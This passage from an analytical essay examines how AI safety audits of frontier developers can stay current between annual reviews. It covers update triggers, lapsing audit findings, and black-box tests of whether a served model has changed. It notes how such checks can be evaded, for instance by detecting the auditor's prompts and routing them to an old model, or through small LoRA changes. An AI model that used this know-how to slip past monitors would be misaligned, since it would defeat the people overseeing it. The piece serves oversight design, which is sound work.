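Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice have a more useful duty. For each model with systemic risk, they give the Commission a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, new ways of using the model, serious incidents and better methods of testing. If a change is deliberate, they must finish the update before customers get the new version. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

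Of these rules, the code's comes closest to matching how AI systems change in practice, because it covers much more than changes to the weights. Its weakness is that the developer decides, at least at first, whether a change is material.

### The Illinois wording

In Illinois, developers must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The developer's report covers matters such as the model's capabilities and its potential to create catastrophic risk.

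The Act doesn't appear to define "substantially modified". Its computing threshold includes later training, but that threshold determines which models the law covers, not which updates need a new report. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a monthly update is routine or a substantial modification.

The developer writes the transparency report itself. A substantial modification doesn't bring forward the outside audit, which remains annual.

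### Triggers in developers' own protocols

Early safety protocols set numerical triggers for new tests. In 2023, Anthropic promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing used in training, adjusted for better training methods, so doubling both the computing and the efficiency of training is a fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, set the trigger at twofold, and Google DeepMind's first protocol, from 2024, aimed for sixfold. None of the companies could point to an agreed reason for its number. If a model's effective compute grew 36-fold in stages, OpenAI's trigger would have required five rounds of tests, while Google DeepMind's target would have called for two.

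Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit of three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable with very little extra computing. Anthropic doubled its limit to six months in 2024.

Newer protocols depend more on judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. It also covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as offering fine-tuning, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. Anthropic now relies mainly on regularly scheduled Risk Reports, although an internal model that poses much greater risks also triggers a separate analysis.

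Judgement is more flexible than a fixed threshold, and computing power has become a poor guide to what a model can do. But if the company kept proper records, an auditor could easily have checked whether effective compute had grown fourfold, whereas it is much harder to show that managers should have noticed an old report no longer applied.

A trigger based on measured ability would be better than either, but the developer would have to test each version to know whether it needs a new review. One solution is to run a few quick, inexpensive tests on every version and the full set whenever the scores rise sharply.

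### Three changes under each rule

Suppose a developer makes a popular chatbot that isn't a high-risk system under EU law, and that one of these changes follows:

- Friendlier tone: the developer retrains the model slightly to sound warmer. As a side effect, it refuses 97% of dangerous requests instead of 99%.
- New tools: the developer lets the model send emails and run programs on users' computers. The weights stay the same.
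- Customer's fine-tuning: a shop uses the developer's service to train its own version on 10 million tokens of polite customer emails.

The table shows whether each change would require a new review or report. The first row covers a hypothetical case in which FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device, and the second covers one in which the chatbot is part of a high-risk system.

| Rule | Friendlier tone | New tools | Customer's fine-tuning |
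|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Yes, unless the plan allows it and the new version passes the agreed tests | Yes, unless the plan allows it | Yes, unless the plan allows customers' versions |
| EU substantial modification | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance | Probably | Possibly, and the shop might take on the provider's duties |
| EU one-third rule | No, because the original developer made the change | No, because there was no training | No, because it used too little computing |
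| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer notices the drop and considers it material | Yes, if material | Unclear |
| Illinois | Unclear | Unclear, because the weights are the same | Probably not |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework | No, unless ability also jumps | Yes, if earlier reports no longer apply | Only when OpenAI first offers fine-tuning |
| Anthropic's 2024 and current policies | At the next scheduled round | At the next scheduled round | Perhaps never |

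New tools are the easiest change to deal with, because the developer knows it is adding them and the Code of Practice mentions them. The friendlier tone is harder, because the developer thinks of it as a matter of style, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o, and nobody will report the drop in refusals unless someone measures it. Even an FDA plan would miss that drop if its tests measured only how friendly the model sounded.

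The shop's fine-tuned version is the most likely to get no review at all. The change is too small to trigger the compute rule, and rules for the developer's own models may not cover it. Reviewing every customer's version separately would be impractical, so a better rule would require a review of the fine-tuning service and an automatic safety test of each version.

Most of these rules also leave the developer to assess its own change and write its own report. However, an FDA application always involves an outside reviewer, and a substantial modification in the EU does so for some products, including many medical devices.

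### Money as a measure, and the lack of one for AI

Before they start testing, financial auditors decide how large an error must be to count as material, often starting from about 5% of a company's annual profit before tax. For a company that earns $200 million, that is $10 million, so a $50,000 mistake in travel expenses doesn't matter much by itself. Because every error is measured in dollars, the auditor can add a $6 million mistake in sales to a $5 million mistake in wages and see that together they exceed the limit.

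Auditors still need judgement. SEC staff have warned since 1999 that an error below 5% can be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. But the auditor and the company at least agree on the unit of measurement.

AI has no such unit. Nobody knows how to add a two-point drop in refusals to a new email tool and a week without a filter. Several measures could each do part of the job:

- Computing power is easy to record, but it says little about safety, as the fine-tuning example shows.
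- Ability can be measured by test scores, or by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model can usually complete. This would reveal a model that has become more dangerous in the wrong hands, but not one that has become more willing to help.
- Behaviour can be measured by giving the old and new versions the same dangerous requests and comparing how often they refuse. The test has to be large. With 1,000 requests, a drop from 99% to 97% would show up clearly about nine times in ten. With 100, it would usually look like chance.
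- Exposure combines behaviour with scale. If 1,000 of a chatbot's users make a dangerous request each day, the same drop means 30 harmful answers a day instead of 10.
- Expected harm in money would allow auditors to add up different risks, as they do in finance. But experts disagree too much about the chance of a catastrophe for the total to mean much.

Exposure is the most informative of these for everyday harms, but it is less suitable for rare catastrophes, because one useful answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than thousands of rude ones.

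But a single unit may not be necessary. The FDA doesn't have one for medical devices. It agrees on a separate margin with each manufacturer for each important measure. An AI developer could do the same for each finding in an audit. For example, a finding about refusals might remain valid until the refusal rate on an agreed test falls by more than one point, and a finding about hijacked models might remain valid until the developer adds a tool that can send messages or spend money.

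The developer shouldn't set these margins alone, since it would have an incentive to make them wide. Each new version should also be compared with the last version that outsiders reviewed, as in FDA's example of the intensive care monitor, where the comparison is with the original device. If the developer compared each version only with the one before and allowed a one-point drop each time, ten updates could lower the refusal rate from 99% to 89% without requiring a review.

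## Can an audit be kept current between annual visits?

An auditor can visit more than once a year, or leave software running that keeps checking between visits. Accountants and AI researchers have tried versions of both, but nobody appears to have combined them yet to audit a frontier developer's safety protocol.

### On request, on a calendar or after an event

If reviews are voluntary, a company can schedule them for a quiet month or one when it expects to pass, or stop commissioning them. Most of METR's reviews of Anthropic are voluntary, so readers can't count on another one.

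Reviews on a fixed calendar avoid that problem, and a yearly review is standard in many industries. But staff know when the auditor is coming, and Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees change what they do around the expected date. A team might clear a year's backlog of overdue safety checks in December because the auditor arrives in January. The auditor can partly get around this by asking for records from randomly chosen weeks throughout the year. More frequent visits would also help, but they take up staff time, and people tire of them.

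A company can also tie reviews to events, such as a major release or a serious incident. When a release prompts the review, any extra care staff take beforehand comes at the right time. But a review can delay the release, which companies will resist. Long periods may also pass without an event, and an incident can prompt a review only once someone notices it. Anthropic, for example, took weeks to recognise the serving faults of August 2025.

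Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months even for a company that wants the most thorough approach, because more frequent reviews may not be worth the cost. That is reasonable when a team has to arrange interviews, but less convincing for checks that a computer can run overnight.

### A certificate with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose occasional in-depth studies of governance, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including how the model responds to customers and whether anyone has altered its settings.

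Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding lapses. Readers could then see which parts of an audit still hold, instead of having to trust or distrust the whole report.

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot on the first day of every month. An auditor spends January on site and publishes four findings on 1 February, each with a condition.

| Finding | It lapses if | How the auditor would know |
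|---|---|---|
| Staff complete and sign every promised test before each release | The release procedure changes, or a release has no signed test | Software matches releases to test records |
| The model refuses 99% of 1,000 dangerous requests | The rate falls by more than one point | The auditor's software repeats the test on each new version |
| A classifier screens all traffic for weapons questions | Any route to the model goes unscreened for more than an hour | Test questions go through every platform each hour |
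| A hijacked model can't send messages or spend money | The developer adds a tool that can do either | The developer gives notice, and software compares the list of tools every day |

The rest of the year might go like this:

- March and April: the updates are routine. Refusals stay close to 99%, and all four findings stand.
- May: the developer makes the chatbot friendlier, and refusals drop to 97.2%. The finding lapses on 1 May. The June update brings the rate back to 98.9%, and the auditor reads a sample of answers before reinstating the finding on 4 June.
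- July: an engineer's mistake leaves the classifier off on one cloud platform for three hours. The finding lapses. The auditor spends two weeks working out what happened and whether it could happen elsewhere, then reinstates it.
- September: the chatbot gets a tool for sending email. The developer warned the auditor in August, so she has already tested the tool. On release day she replaces the old finding with a narrower one, that a hijacked model can email only people the user has approved.
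- November: an AI reviewer takes over from one of the two people who approve releases. The finding on the release procedure lapses. With one release a month, the auditor will have only three cases by the end of January, so she leaves it lapsed until her next long visit.

With only a yearly audit, a customer who read the February report in December would still believe that a hijacked chatbot couldn't send messages, and would be relying on a release procedure the company had replaced.

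The scheme depends on how the conditions are chosen. A developer that could choose its own might allow refusals to fall by ten points before anything lapsed. And the software can detect only changes that someone thought of in January, so if teenagers took up the chatbot in June, none of the four conditions would cover it.

### Is it still the same model?

All of this assumes customers are using the model the auditor tested. An auditor inside the company can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file she tested, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers. But she has to trust that she has seen all the servers, which isn't necessary for an outside check through an ordinary customer account.

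Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that needs only the model's answers. Adapted to an audit, it would work like this:

1. During the audit, the auditor sends the model 25 prompts about ten times each and saves the 250 answers. The answers to a prompt vary, because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. Months later, she sends the same prompts through a customer account and collects another 250 answers.
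3. Software lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. "The bank was founded in 1972" and "The bank was opened in 1972" match in five positions out of six.
4. The software compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets.

If S is the average similarity between two answers, and A and B are the two sets, the distance between the sets is:

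S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Suppose answers from the same set match in 20 positions on average. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different sets should also match in about 20, so the distance should be close to zero. If they match in only 17, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a gap that large, the software repeatedly shuffles all 500 answers into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much.

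In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4% of the time. The alterations included hidden watermarks and weights stored with fewer digits to save computing. The test detected the mildest reduction in digits much less often. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of Meta's open Llama models that nine companies were selling in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per test. They used a stricter false alarm rate of 1%, so chance alone should have flagged fewer than one of the 31. The test flagged 11. Some were further from Meta's originals than a completely different model would have been. An audit of Meta's own weights would have told those companies' customers little about what they were getting. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose versions all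 passed. The paper discloses this.)

A cheaper method uses token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record these numbers. Because the numbers vary from one request to the next, the researchers average them over several requests and test whether the averages have changed.

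The methods were compared on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The accuracy score in the table is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of sampling one model hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

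The changes were deliberately small, which is hard on the comparison of answers. Log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also watched 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. None were in the 19 OpenAI services. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so nobody outside those companies can confirm what happened.

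### What the identity checks miss

Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. A service can also make testing for changes more expensive. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not through its own service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, from February 2026, studies low-cost ways to detect changes with only an ordinary customer's access.

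All the methods Chauvin and colleagues compared struggled to detect LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A dishonest company could also learn to recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the old model. The auditor can make this harder by varying her prompts and using accounts the company doesn't know are hers.

A pass on Gao and colleagues' test is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answered differently from OpenAI's. But the paper cautions that a pass doesn't certify that a seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts the tester used.

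Some of the most important changes happen outside the model. If an engineer switches off a weapons classifier, the model's answer to the prompt "x" stays the same. Hidden instructions can differ between products, so a test of xAI's service for programmers might not have detected the edits to Grok's instructions on X. Rare faults, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, are also hard to detect.

A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, because new chips can trigger a failure as easily as new weights. If a developer updates its model every month, the auditor should expect at least 12 failed tests a year, match them to the company's release records, and investigate any that have no matching release.

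A zero-knowledge proof that an answer came from a particular model would be much stronger, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

### Quarterly tests of AI agents

The closest commercial example of a combined scheme began in October 2026. The AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2 reports, partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Together they offer a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls and certification under AIUC-1, a standard for how agents behave. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

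AIUC-1 tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and are repeated at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, whose agents help with audits, already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it earned the certificate. Firms can divide the work, as in AIUC's partnership with Schellman, where AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate while Schellman collects the audit evidence.

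The formula for how long a yearly finding lasts also works for more frequent tests. If m is the average number of material changes between tests, the latest result holds for this share of the time:

(1 − e^(−m)) ÷ m

| Average rate of material changes | Yearly tests | Quarterly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve a year | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| Five a year | 20% | 57% | 82% |
| One a year | 63% | 88% | 96% |

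Quarterly testing is a big improvement, but for a system that changes every month, the latest result would still be out of date about two thirds of the time. Testing after each change would do better than any of these schedules, if the company reports its changes.

The certification also has a narrower purpose than an audit of a safety protocol. It shows that an agent resisted a set of attacks, but not whether the company that trained the underlying model kept its promises about weapons tests. KPMG, which had its own AI system certified, lists Harvey and Cursor among the other certified companies. Harvey sells tools for legal work and Cursor sells tools for programming, and neither is a leading frontier developer.

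AIUC has an unusual mix of incentives. It earns money from certificates, and it also accredits the auditors who work with its standard. But an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, which is a reason to be strict that most auditors don't have. Insurance policies have a maximum payout, though, so this works better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes. (Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC, including its co-founder Rajiv Dattani.)

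The criteria for SOC 2 reports may soon change as well. The AICPA is taking comments on new ones until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### Bridge letters

SOC 2 reports also leave gaps. If a payroll company's report covers the year to 30 September, a customer whose financial year ends on 31 December has no report for the last three months. The payroll company usually fills the gap with a bridge letter, also called a gap letter, in which its managers state whether its controls have changed materially since 30 September.

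Managers sign the letter, and the auditor neither writes it nor tests anything for it. It is still worth having, because managers who sign a false statement risk losing customers or being sued. But they can report only what they know. Anthropic's managers could have signed such a letter in good faith at any time during the 11 months when nobody noticed the gap in one of its weapons classifiers.

An AI developer could improve on the bridge letter by attaching evidence, such as a list of every release since the audit with its test results. Customers could then check this evidence, and the next auditor could verify that the list was complete.

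### Continuous auditing in finance

Accountants have worked on continuous auditing for more than 30 years. Around 1990, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories built an early system that checked the company's billing data as computers processed it. Continuous auditing suits transactions that follow fixed rules. A manufacturer's auditor could use software to compare all 8,000 supplier payments with their orders and delivery records, avoiding the uncertainty of a sample of 59.

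Audit firms now sell ways to keep an audit current between annual visits as a normal part of their work. Forvis Mazars' *AI in SOC Examinations* (2026), a notice for a training session, promotes software that gathers evidence directly from a client's systems and tests every case, while people still make the final judgement. The firm has a service to sell, and the notice gives no figures on whether the software finds more errors.

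Software that checks every payment avoids sampling error, but it would still pass a payment if staff had worked together to fake matching documents. It could check an AI developer's approvals and logs in the same way, with similar limits.

### Cost and access

One objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues place fully continuous auditing at the highest of their four assurance levels, which they price at several million dollars a year. Even a small scheme can be too expensive for outsiders to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues mention a volunteer project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

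A large developer can easily afford the automated part of keeping an audit current. Paying people to investigate what the software finds is the expensive part, but most of that work would replace work they would otherwise do on a long annual visit. For a small company, quarterly tests and a list of releases would probably be enough.

Standing access worries security staff more than a short visit does, because someone who steals an auditor's password in March could still be using it in October. Homewood and colleagues cite the theft of Capital One's customer data by a former employee of the bank's cloud provider, who exploited a badly configured system.

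Much of the monitoring doesn't need that kind of access. The auditor can run identity checks and ask test questions through an ordinary account. The developer can run the auditor's software on the logs, using its own computers, and send out only the results, such as "140 changes, 139 approvals". The developer could tamper with the software, so the auditor would have to inspect it on her visits and compare some results with the original logs. Some risk of deception would remain, but much less than with no checks between visits.

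### Auditors who become managers

An auditor who is always present may end up helping to run the company. If she tells engineers how to fix a problem, she will later be checking her own advice. If no release can go ahead until she has looked at it, she has become one of the people who approve releases. Desai raises a similar concern about firms that help design the controls they later assess.

A clear division of work would deal with most of this. The developer runs its own monitoring and decides what to fix. The auditor checks that the monitoring works and announces when a finding has lapsed. The auditor can explain why it lapsed but shouldn't choose the repair. This division will be hard to keep to during an emergency, when the auditor may know more about the fault than anyone else. In that case, a different team should review the repair.

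### Alarms that nobody acts on

A test with a 1% false alarm rate, run every hour, will produce about 88 false alarms a year for each model. Staff who have investigated 50 false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey by counting a change only when the signal rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold keeps false alarms rare but misses smaller changes. An auditor could instead respond to a weak alarm by running a longer test, and call a person only if the longer test also raises an alarm.

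Companies may also ignore real alarms. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses to a bad finding, from carrying on as normal to delaying releases until the company complies in every area. They suggest that an ambitious company commit in advance to delaying releases over failures in a few key areas. For example, it might promise not to release a new model while its weapons classifier has an unexplained gap.

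A certificate that lapses publicly puts pressure on companies that haven't made such a promise, because customers can see when a finding stopped being valid. But if a false alarm could void a certificate immediately, developers would insist on very loose conditions. A fairer rule would suspend the finding at once and give the auditor a week or two to investigate before restoring or withdrawing it.
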